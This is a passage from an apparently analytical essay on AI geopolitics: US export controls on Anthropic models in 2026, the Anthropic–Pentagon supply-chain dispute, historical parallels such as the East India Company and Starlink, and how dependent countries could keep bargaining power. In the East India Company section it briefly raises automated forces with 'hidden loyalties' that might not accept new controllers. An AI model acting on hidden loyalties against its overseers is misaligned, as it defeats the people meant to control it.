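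Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was also new. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power. Rozenshtein still considers the legal theory plausible, because export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might include such information. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to have the order struck down, but the order's withdrawal may leave the court with nothing to decide.

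On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter whether he had followed the consultation procedure in the 2018 law and whether unrestricted models could do the same things as Anthropic's (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

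Members of Congress and American customers had someone to question or sue, but foreign governments had no part in the procedure. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that African governments learned of the order from the news. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

### Restrictions after the June order

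In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 model without a formal order. The government had asked it to offer the model only to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Mayer Brown quotes a developer, evidently OpenAI, as saying that it had told the government who these partners were and that the limit was a "short-term step". OpenAI also said that such reviews were not sustainable. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have also let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

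Britain was affected on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests many frontier models before their release, did not receive it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, but that the institute had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

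Later that month, the White House asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. A US official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the decision (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

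The request did little immediate harm because British businesses could still use released models. But only the American developers can provide early access to American models, and Washington had very little to lose by withholding it from one institute. Withholding early access would have been a stronger threat than the June order in terms of how hard it was to find a substitute and how little the sender would lose, even though much less was at stake.

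### Testing the June order

Washington made no demand of any foreign government in June, so the order was not a threat to any country. The law professor Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not see it as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. He is probably right about the intention, but the order still shows how a deliberate threat of the same kind might have worked.

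It would have been weak partly because the models were so new. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and the Atlantic Council notes that few institutions depended on it. But some businesses had already built it into their operations and had to stop mid-task, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If a country had relied on such a model for a tenth of its output and had no fallback, losing it for 18 days would have reduced its annual output by about half a percent.

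Most customers also had good substitutes. They could use Anthropic's older models or switch to OpenAI. Both companies are American, so neither option would have helped if Washington had ordered every American developer to stop. In that case, foreign customers could have turned to Chinese open-weight models, which were much cheaper. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $50 for Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026). People who search software for vulnerabilities would have lost the most, since open-weight models are furthest behind at that task.

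The order harmed the United States itself because it also took the models away from Americans. It led to a lawsuit and questions from Congress, and it gave foreign customers a reason to distrust every American developer. Rozenshtein observed at the time that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly.

Much of this harm arose because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. Lutnick's list of approved organisations and the American-only release of Mythos 5.1 largely avoided this problem. If developers learn to verify who their customers are, Washington could cut off a single country without interrupting access for everyone else. Countries are also likely to rely more on AI than they did in June 2026. Cutting off a country would then be both easier and more damaging, and the country's main protection would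 be having good substitutes.

### Encryption, chips and a prosecutor's email

Governments have tried to restrict software before. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption, which protects messages from eavesdroppers, as a munition, so American companies sold foreigners a weaker version. A common export limit was a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took about eight days of computing to find the key to a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser.

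The government had lifted most of these controls by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the controls' failure to academic publications, open-source software and pressure from industry. The Atlantic Council also credits European governments for acting together, and notes that African countries benefited only afterwards. It worries that AI could end up with the same two tiers, a full version for Americans and a weaker one for foreigners.

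The failure of the encryption controls is good evidence that governments will struggle to contain open-weight models, which spread in much the same way, but it is weaker evidence about closed models. Once someone had published an encryption method, programmers anywhere could run it on an ordinary computer. A closed frontier model never leaves the developer's data centre, and a foreigner who obtained it would still need a large number of chips.

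The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 divided countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. Eighteen close allies, including France, Germany and Japan, could import them fairly freely. Countries under an arms embargo could import almost none. Most others received a national quota of computing power, which Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) called unprecedented. The rule also restricted exports of the trained parameters of closed models built with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but not those of open models, according to Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models*. Several allies objected to being placed in the middle tier. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect.

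A quota on chips doesn't interrupt any service, so it is less alarming than an order like the one in June. It could be more damaging in the long run, because an open-weight substitute needs chips too. In the invented example, the substitute recovered four fifths of the dependent output. If a quota left the country with enough chips to recover only half that amount, the substitute would recover two fifths, and exposure would rise from 2 to 6 percent of output. A supplier that controls chips can therefore make a stronger threat to withhold models later.

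US sanctions can also target a single person. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, partly over its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied ever suspending services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court during the process that disconnected Khan. The dispute over who made the decision is a warning, because an institution that depends on a supplier may not know in advance whether the supplier would resist an order, obey it or do more than it required.

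By the three conditions, this was a weak threat. The sender lost almost nothing by it, but the prosecutor could easily find another email provider. That July the court's judges refused to withdraw the warrants, and before the end of the year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

### Whether cut-offs drive customers away

The court's decision illustrates the main objection to premise 5, which is that a supplier loses some of its power whenever it cuts someone off. Emerson expected the weaker side of an unequal relationship to look for alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski say that coercion encourages its targets to leave, and that repeated coercion makes them leave faster.

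Many people made this prediction about the June order. Fortune (2026) called the damage irreversible because customers now knew they needed a fallback, and reported that many more American businesses were also discussing open models. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* quotes Niels Provos, a former Google security manager, as saying that the policy encouraged companies everywhere to adopt cheaper Chinese models, and reports that Microsoft was considering how to offer such models itself. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects some countries to choose Chinese AI for the same reason. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further and argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

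Most of this evidence covers what customers said in the weeks after the order, not what they later bought. A better example is OpenAI's decision to block access to its models from China in July 2024. Chinese developers quickly offered OpenAI's customers discounts and help switching. But China already had capable developers, and most countries do not. For them, leaving an American supplier often means depending on a Chinese one. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded, but Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could stop its companies from releasing the next one. The Atlantic Council estimates that Africa would need five to ten years to build its own AI capacity.

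The history of the telegraph suggests that ending dependence on a foreign supplier can be slow and incomplete, even for a great power. When Britain censored messages on its cables to southern Africa during the Boer War, France and Germany invested in cables of their own. By 1914 Germany had been investing for more than a decade, but many of its new cables passed through waters that the British navy controlled. Europe has had more success with Galileo, its alternative to the American GPS, but the system took decades and billions of euros to build.

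The risk of losing customers is also a weaker deterrent when more is at stake. Suppose the host state's AI companies earn $200 billion a year abroad, and cutting off one country leads customers elsewhere to move 5 percent of their spending to other suppliers. The companies would lose about $10 billion a year. A government would be foolish to accept that loss to win a trade dispute worth $1 billion, but it might accept it readily in a war or a confrontation that could lead to one. Fear of losing customers is therefore a good reason to expect few cut-offs in ordinary times, but it offers much less protection in a serious crisis, when a dependent country would probably need the service most.

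## Whether AI companies escape the states that host them

Premise 6 is that states cannot command the suppliers. The export order of June 2026 is evidence against this, because Anthropic switched off two models worldwide to comply. But companies sometimes refuse governments, and a government that relies heavily on a company may hesitate to give it orders. Disputes between the two are the best evidence, since they show which side could make the other yield and what it would have lost by doing so.

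### Companies as powers in their own right

The political economist Susan Strange argued in *The Retreat of the State* (1996) that markets had become stronger than most governments on many important matters. In her account, new technology cost more to develop and went out of date sooner, so companies had to sell worldwide to recover their costs, and governments had to compete to attract them. Her examples of authority outside the state included telecommunications companies, insurers, the big accountancy firms and the mafia.

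Strange thought that some of the power states had lost had moved from weak states to strong ones, some had moved to markets and companies, and nobody exercised the rest any longer. She also thought the United States had kept far more influence than other governments. Her book therefore supports both conclusions, since companies could outgrow most states while their host state also gained power.

In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, similarly argued that a few technology companies exercised a form of sovereignty over the digital world, where they set the rules and governments often could not. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, though no law required it. The political scientist Stephen Walt replied in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021)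 that such companies had no armed force and still operated under the laws of states.

Bremmer has since revised his account. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), he and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman argued that governments could not regulate AI without giving the companies a role in the process. In *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), he argued that technology companies had indeed become more powerful, but that in the United States their power was fusing with the government's instead of replacing it. This conceded much to his critics, although he found the new outcome at least as worrying.

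### What a host state controls

A host state can easily exert control over most of an AI company's property and staff. A data centre needs land, building permits and a connection to the power grid, and officials or regulated utilities can refuse all of these. Executives and engineers live in the country, where police can arrest them and courts can fine them. A company could leave, but it would have to get its chips and trained models past the state's export controls, and it would then be subject to a new host state.

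China has used these powers bluntly. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, publicly criticised the country's financial regulators. Within two weeks they halted a share sale by his payments company, Ant Group, that would have raised more than $34 billion. Ma later gave up control of Ant. The state won easily, but Chinese technology shares fell sharply in the wider crackdown that followed, and by 2025 President Xi Jinping was publicly reassuring entrepreneurs, including Ma.

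An American president has less freedom. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back. But a company that wins such a case still depends on its host state, because it has used one part of the state against another, and the ruling protects it only if officials obey the court.

### The East India Company

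The English East India Company came closer than any modern company to being a state. *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), by Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman, calls it a company-state, a company that traded for profit and held sovereign powers, such as the power to wage war and make treaties, under a charter from its home ruler. Such charters let European rulers extend their influence overseas largely at investors' expense.

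Elizabeth I granted the East India Company its charter in 1600, with a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Charles II later added the right to make war on non-Christian rulers. But these legal rights did not make the company strong enough to defeat the Mughal Empire. After going to war with the empire in 1686, it had to pay a fine and ask the emperor's forgiveness.

By the 1750s the empire was breaking up. In 1757 the company's commander, Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 troops, after conspiring with one of the ruler's generals. In 1765 the emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Clive expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year, when the British government's whole revenue was about £10 million. The taxes paid for more soldiers, most of them Indian, who conquered more land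 to tax. William Dalrymple, in *The Anarchy* (2019), puts the company's army at nearly 200,000 men in 1803.

The surplus fell far short of Clive's forecast. Wars and corruption used up much of the money, and a terrible famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770. In the financial crisis of 1772 the company ran out of cash and asked the British government for a loan. Parliament used the opportunity to begin taking control of the company.

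| Year | What Parliament did | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent it £1.4 million, named a governor-general and council for Bengal, and made it show ministers its correspondence from India | Its trade, taxes and army |
| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct its civil, military and tax policy | Its trade and most appointments |
| 1813 | Opened trade with India to other British merchants | Its monopolies on tea and on trade with China |
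| 1833 | Ended its trading business | The administration of India |
| 1858 | Transferred its territory and army to the Crown after the Indian rebellion of 1857 | A dividend for its shareholders |

The company had ways to resist. Many members of Parliament owned its shares. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed putting it under commissioners chosen by Parliament, and the company campaigned against him. King George III, who disliked Fox for his own reasons, pressed the House of Lords to reject the bill and then dismissed the government. The company accepted the milder 1784 Act. In 1833 Parliament compensated the shareholders with a guaranteed dividend of 10.5 percent a year, which Indian taxpayers paid. The 1773 rescue also harmed Britain, because Parliament helped the company sell its surplus tea in America, and colonists in Boston threw the tea into the harbour.

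Distance was one source of the East India Company's power. A letter to India and its reply could take a year, so governors there started wars that the directors in London had not wanted. The company could also raise its own taxes and soldiers in India. But it existed under English law, its charter had to be renewed every 20 years, and its directors and most of its shareholders lived in Britain. It also relied on the Royal Navy. So when the Crown took over India in 1858, the company could petition against the change but could not prevent it. Many of its European soldiers protested at being transferred to the Crown without their consent, and thousands took their discharge, but they did not fight to keep India for the company.

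The East India Company's history is better evidence that a company can rule foreign countries than that it can escape its host state. The company overthrew governments in India but never came close to overthrowing the British government, which eventually took over the company's conquests. If an AI company followed that precedent, any power it gained over dependent states would eventually pass to its host state.

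An AI company is in some ways easier to supervise than the East India Company was. Washington can contact a data centre in Virginia at once, and no AI company has a charter to make war. However, 19 years passed between the grant of Bengal's taxes to the East India Company and Parliament's 1784 Act, and another 74 before the company lost India. A legislature that moved at that speed might act too late if AI gave a company power much faster. Parliament also benefited because the East India Company's soldiers would accept a new employer, whereas automated forces with hidden loyalties might not.

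### Starlink in Ukraine

In 2022, a decision by one businessman, Elon Musk, affected the war in Ukraine. His rocket company, SpaceX, owns the satellite internet service Starlink. When Russia invaded that February, hackers disabled thousands of modems on another satellite network that Ukraine's military used. Two days later, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Musk for help, and he switched Starlink on over Ukraine within hours. Ukrainian forces soon relied on it to communicate and operate drones.

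Musk has confirmed that in 2022 he refused an urgent Ukrainian request to provide Starlink coverage as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, for an attack on Russia's fleet. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, confirmed in February 2023 that the company had also taken steps to limit the use of Starlink for controlling drones.

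Other parts of the story are disputed. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off existing coverage near Crimea during the attack. Musk replied that there had been no coverage there to turn off, and Isaacson accepted the correction. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown around Kherson as Ukrainian troops were advancing in the autumn of 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

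The confirmed refusal alone shows that a private owner decided where an army could use its weapons. Ukraine could not make him change his decision, because it had no comparable substitute for Starlink and no authority over SpaceX. The US government had that authority but chose to pay SpaceX instead, and in June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with the company to provide Starlink in Ukraine.

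The United States may later have tried to use Starlink as leverage itself. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a deal on minerals. Musk denied the report. If it is right, the state that hosts Musk's company could by then use the power he had over Ukraine in 2022, as the second conclusion would predict.

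SpaceX also has more leverage over Washington than most companies do. When Musk and Trump quarrelled in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, and Musk said he would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA used to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them vital to the Pentagon and NASA. Each side could have hurt the other badly and neither did, so the case shows less obedience to the state than the other evidence on American companies does.

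### The terms that Anthropic refused

The longest dispute between an AI developer and its host state began over a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department's terms of use already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

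In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

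On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security and keeping it out of military work. Or he might treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

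Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Departments such as Hegseth's had up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Sources give different dates for the designation because it happened in steps. Hegseth announced it on 27 February, but the formal determination is dated 3 March, according to an appeals court order published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei new contract language and told him they were "very close".

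### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures that month and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. She also found that the company should have had a chance to respond beforehand, and that the law Hegseth cited did not let him ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

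On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised. The majority considered the company's good intentions irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

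The majority's reading depended on the statute's phrase "otherwise manipulate", which it took to mean "arrange, operate, or control" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Anthropic objected that this turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to any government contractor. It asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had announced no decision by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

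For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and prevent contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it cannot use this ruling to keep Anthropic out of the rest of the government. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* describes a deal Anthropic announced on 27 October that gives agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude. The company says about 500 federal, state and local government organisations use Claude.

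### Who could make whom yield

Neither side got what it wanted. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and Hegseth kept Anthropic from having any say over military operations but did not get the unrestricted Claude he had asked for. Michael still had not changed his position on 20 November, when he told CNBC, "They're definitely supply chain risks to the Department of War", as reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

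Losing the contract alone would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year ($200 million over two years), or about 0.3 percent of its annualised revenue of $30 billion at the end of March. The order to contractors threatened the company far more, since many large American companies do some work for the military. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries. The law therefore restrained the government most where its economic leverage was greatest. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, so investors were evidently willing to accept the remaining risk.

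The department was also able to refuse Anthropic's terms because it had other suppliers. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May it had agreements to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. The rough measure of exposure used for dependent states also applies here. If a tenth of the department's work relied on frontier AI, and switching suppliers recovered 95 percent of that work, the department would lose only 0.5 percent of its total work. If every developer insisted on the same restrictions and older models recovered only half, it would lose 5 percent. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but their employers kept selling to the department.

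Anthropic had less control over Claude than the dispute suggests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that once the department has a copy of the model, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what users ask it. The company's two restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could still have trained a later version to refuse certain tasks, which was the appeals court's concern, but the department tests each new version before using it. A host state can therefore protect itself from a supplier by holding its own copy of the model, much as a dependent state can.

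Supporters of the government saw the dispute as a matter of principle. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to an essential military supplier keeping control over lawful uses of its product. That is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, but it is harder to see how it justifies forbidding other military suppliers, such as a company that makes army boots, from using Claude for unrelated work like answering customers' emails.

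The dispute is evidence that an American AI company can refuse to sell on the government's terms, which is a much smaller freedom than ignoring the government's orders. Anthropic used the courts throughout, and three months later it complied with the export order. The government never used its strongest option, the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether the company could have resisted that.

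### Model reviews and the White House accord

The government has also obtained a lot of cooperation without going to court. A June 2026 executive order dealt with reviewing new models before release. In practice, officials have often got what they wanted by asking, as with OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6.

Companies may comply because they agree with the government, because they want its contracts or because they expect an order if they refuse. The export order makes that last expectation realistic. An informal request is easier for the government than an order because customers have nothing to challenge in court. It also leaves companies more room to bargain.

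On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies agreed to oversee safety through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force.

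Either side can read the accord as a success. Six of the most valuable companies in the world accepted outside scrutiny, and a government unhappy with the results can still use export controls, contracts or new laws. But the companies avoided binding rules, at least for now. The first real test will come when an auditor finds a serious problem in a model that both its developer and the White House want released.

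### When company and state merge

In that situation, neither side would need to yield, so asking which one would is no help. Bremmer's later account fits some recent events. In June 2025, the US Army made senior technology executives, including some from Meta and OpenAI, part-time lieutenant colonels. Two months later, the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. A government that earns money from chip exports has a financial reason to allow them, even if its security officials advise against it.

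The East India Company had a similar relationship with Parliament. Some of the members who were supposed to supervise the company owned its shares, and from 1767 it paid the government £400,000 a year out of its Indian income. Ministers therefore had reasons to protect the company long before they took it over. The people of Bengal had no vote in either the company or Parliament.

A merger would make power more concentrated than the number of separate organisations suggests. If the executives who run a country's AI and the officials who regulate it always want the same thing, a large decision needs the agreement of one group instead of two. For a dependent state, the result would be almost the same as under the second conclusion, since a single foreign power would control both the models and the export licences. If the two sides shared the gains, people inside the host state would lose a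 check on their government, because the company would no longer refuse to let its model conduct mass surveillance. They would also lose the protection that officials can provide against a company that abuses its customers.

Mergers of this kind may be unstable. Trump and Musk went from close partners to threatening each other in about a week, and the administration blacklisted Anthropic in March but was discussing the use of its Mythos model in April. Elections can also replace the officials involved. Competition between developers makes a merger less complete, because officials who favour one company antagonise the others. The danger would be greater if a single developer was well ahead of the rest and the government could not do without it.

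### Signs that a company had become independent

A company can refuse a contract, criticise a president or win a lawsuit without having escaped its host state, and small companies do all three. It would be much stronger evidence of escape if a company defied a final court order and kept operating, or if a government dropped an order it cared about because too much of its own work would stop without the company. The review of SpaceX's contracts comes closest to the second case so far, though Trump dropped a threat made in a quarrel rather than a considered policy.

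Some signs that a company could escape its host state's control would appear before any confrontation. One is that the state lacks working copies of the models it relies on, or staff who can run them without the developer. Another is that the company could keep its chips running even if the state cut off its power or sent in the police. That would probably require its own power supply and armed protection, or a second country willing to provide both, and that country could then make its own demands. The company would be independent of both countries only if it could play them against each other for years, as some multinationals do over tax. No AI developer has yet moved its main operations out of its host state's reach.

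## How dependent countries could keep bargaining power

A country that hosts no frontier developer cannot change how many companies build frontier models, but premise 3, that suppliers are few, affects it only through the suppliers it could turn to. The premise is false for that country if it can choose between suppliers that are not all under one government's command, or can run a good enough model itself. Premise 5, that suppliers can withhold what others need, is false for it if losing the service would do little harm, or if a cut-off would do too much damage to the supplier and its host state. Its government can therefore try to make the service less vital, improve the substitutes or make a cut-off more damaging to the supplier.

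Using less AI would make a country less dependent on it, but the country would also lose the benefits. It would give up less by using frontier models only for work that needs them. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that a model nearly as capable as the best is enough for the great majority of uses, from manufacturing to shipping. If so, a hospital that builds its booking system around an older model loses little in ordinary times and is unaffected when a government restricts the newest one. The argument is weakest for cyberdefence, where attackers may have a better model.

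### Open-weight models on domestic computers

A country has a better substitute for foreign AI services if it can run an open-weight model on chips inside its borders. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough capacity for government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus a few million for each model adapted to a national language. Their other figures make this estimate plausible. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3, so one copy needs about $2 million to $3 million of hardware, and a hundred copies need about $190 million to $320 million. A hundred copies might be enough for ministries and hospitals, but not for a whole economy.

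Britain has begun to do this. Its public computing capacity for AI grew tenfold within a year of January 2025, and a group of British firms is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. According to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026), science advisers recommended in October that the government also explore a publicly governed British model, while keeping access to the best foreign ones. But a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI, which draws about 5 megawatts.

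Britain also launched a £500 million fund in April 2026 to invest in domestic AI companies. New Statesman's *Who owns the future?* (2026) reports that more than a third of the companies the fund had backed were American-owned, and the government had attached no conditions to stop them moving abroad or selling themselves to a big American company.

A stored model does not improve, so the fallback lags further behind the frontier unless someone releases a newer one. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing new models, and Washington could restrict which models its own companies and allies may use. In July 2026, reports that the American government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models led Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others to defend open models in a joint statement, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite case in Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments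 to keep the parameters in their own storage, with enough chips to run them, because a foreign hosting service can close too. They also recommend regular tests in which critical services switch to the fallback, so that a government knows how good its substitute is before it needs it.

A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly directs the country's own national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

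### Pooled development

Training a frontier model costs more than almost any single country can afford, so some researchers want countries to do it together. Success would add a supplier that neither the United States nor China controls. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* estimates that Europe and other "bridge powers" have, plan or could soon acquire enough computing capacity to produce frontier models in the next few years. Keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. The paper also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, but some of them left those countries for American companies and would have to want to return.

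The EU's plan for AI gigafactories (very large data centres) is the most ambitious attempt to pool resources so far. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the European Commission opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven of them, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. The first should start operating around mid-2028. If each has 100,000 chips, as earlier plans envisaged, all seven would have 700,000 in total, compared with about 550,000 already in a single American data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

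Brookings blames Europe's slow progress mainly on national rivalry over where data centres go and whose company leads. It compares two earlier joint projects. Airbus succeeded because one company was responsible for delivering the aircraft and its first customers had placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud, had a standards association, little capital and nobody responsible for a product, and it produced no competitor to the American clouds. Brookings therefore wants governments to commit to buying jointly developed AI. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. Reserving 1 percent of that for such AI would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the entire gigafactory tender.

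### Galileo, a substitute built by allies

Europe has already paid for its own substitute for the American GPS service. Until May 2000 the US military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. The European Commission proposed an independent satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 1999, despite American objections. It was supposed to start in 2008, with private companies paying two thirds of the deployment cost. The companies and governments could not agree on who would bear the risks, and in 2007 the partnership collapsed and taxpayers took over the funding. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, 17 years after the proposal, and by then the system had cost about €10 billion.

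Galileo protects Europe even when Europeans use GPS, because it gives them a fallback if they lose GPS. Most new phones can receive both signals. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their devices relied on GPS and other systems.

Countries that jointly build an alternative to a foreign AI system become dependent on their partners. Britain helped pay for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, but lost access to its encrypted government signal after leaving the EU. It considered building its own system, at an estimated cost of £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the plan in 2020. A member of a joint AI project would take a similar risk, though it could at least have a vote in how the project was run.

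It is also much easier to catch up in satellite navigation than in frontier AI. A satellite lasts for more than a decade, and knowing a position to within a few metres stays useful however good GPS becomes. The cost of a frontier model at least doubles every year, so a project that needed $1 billion to reach the frontier today would need at least $16 billion in four years. Galileo therefore supports the case for paying for a second-best system that works without anyone's permission, but it gives little reason to try to catch the leader.

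### Promises of access

A guarantee of access doesn't give a country new substitutes, but it makes a cut-off harder for the host state, which would have to break its word. The idea of reserving access to restricted models for "trusted partners" came up at the 2026 summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies. The American order that June exempted trusted partners through a list of organisations that Lutnick could change at any time. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend something closer to an agreement on energy supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies and a remedy if access stops. In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) proposes making sharing the default, so that a government would have to justify withholding a technology, and giving more advanced systems to countries that accept more inspection.

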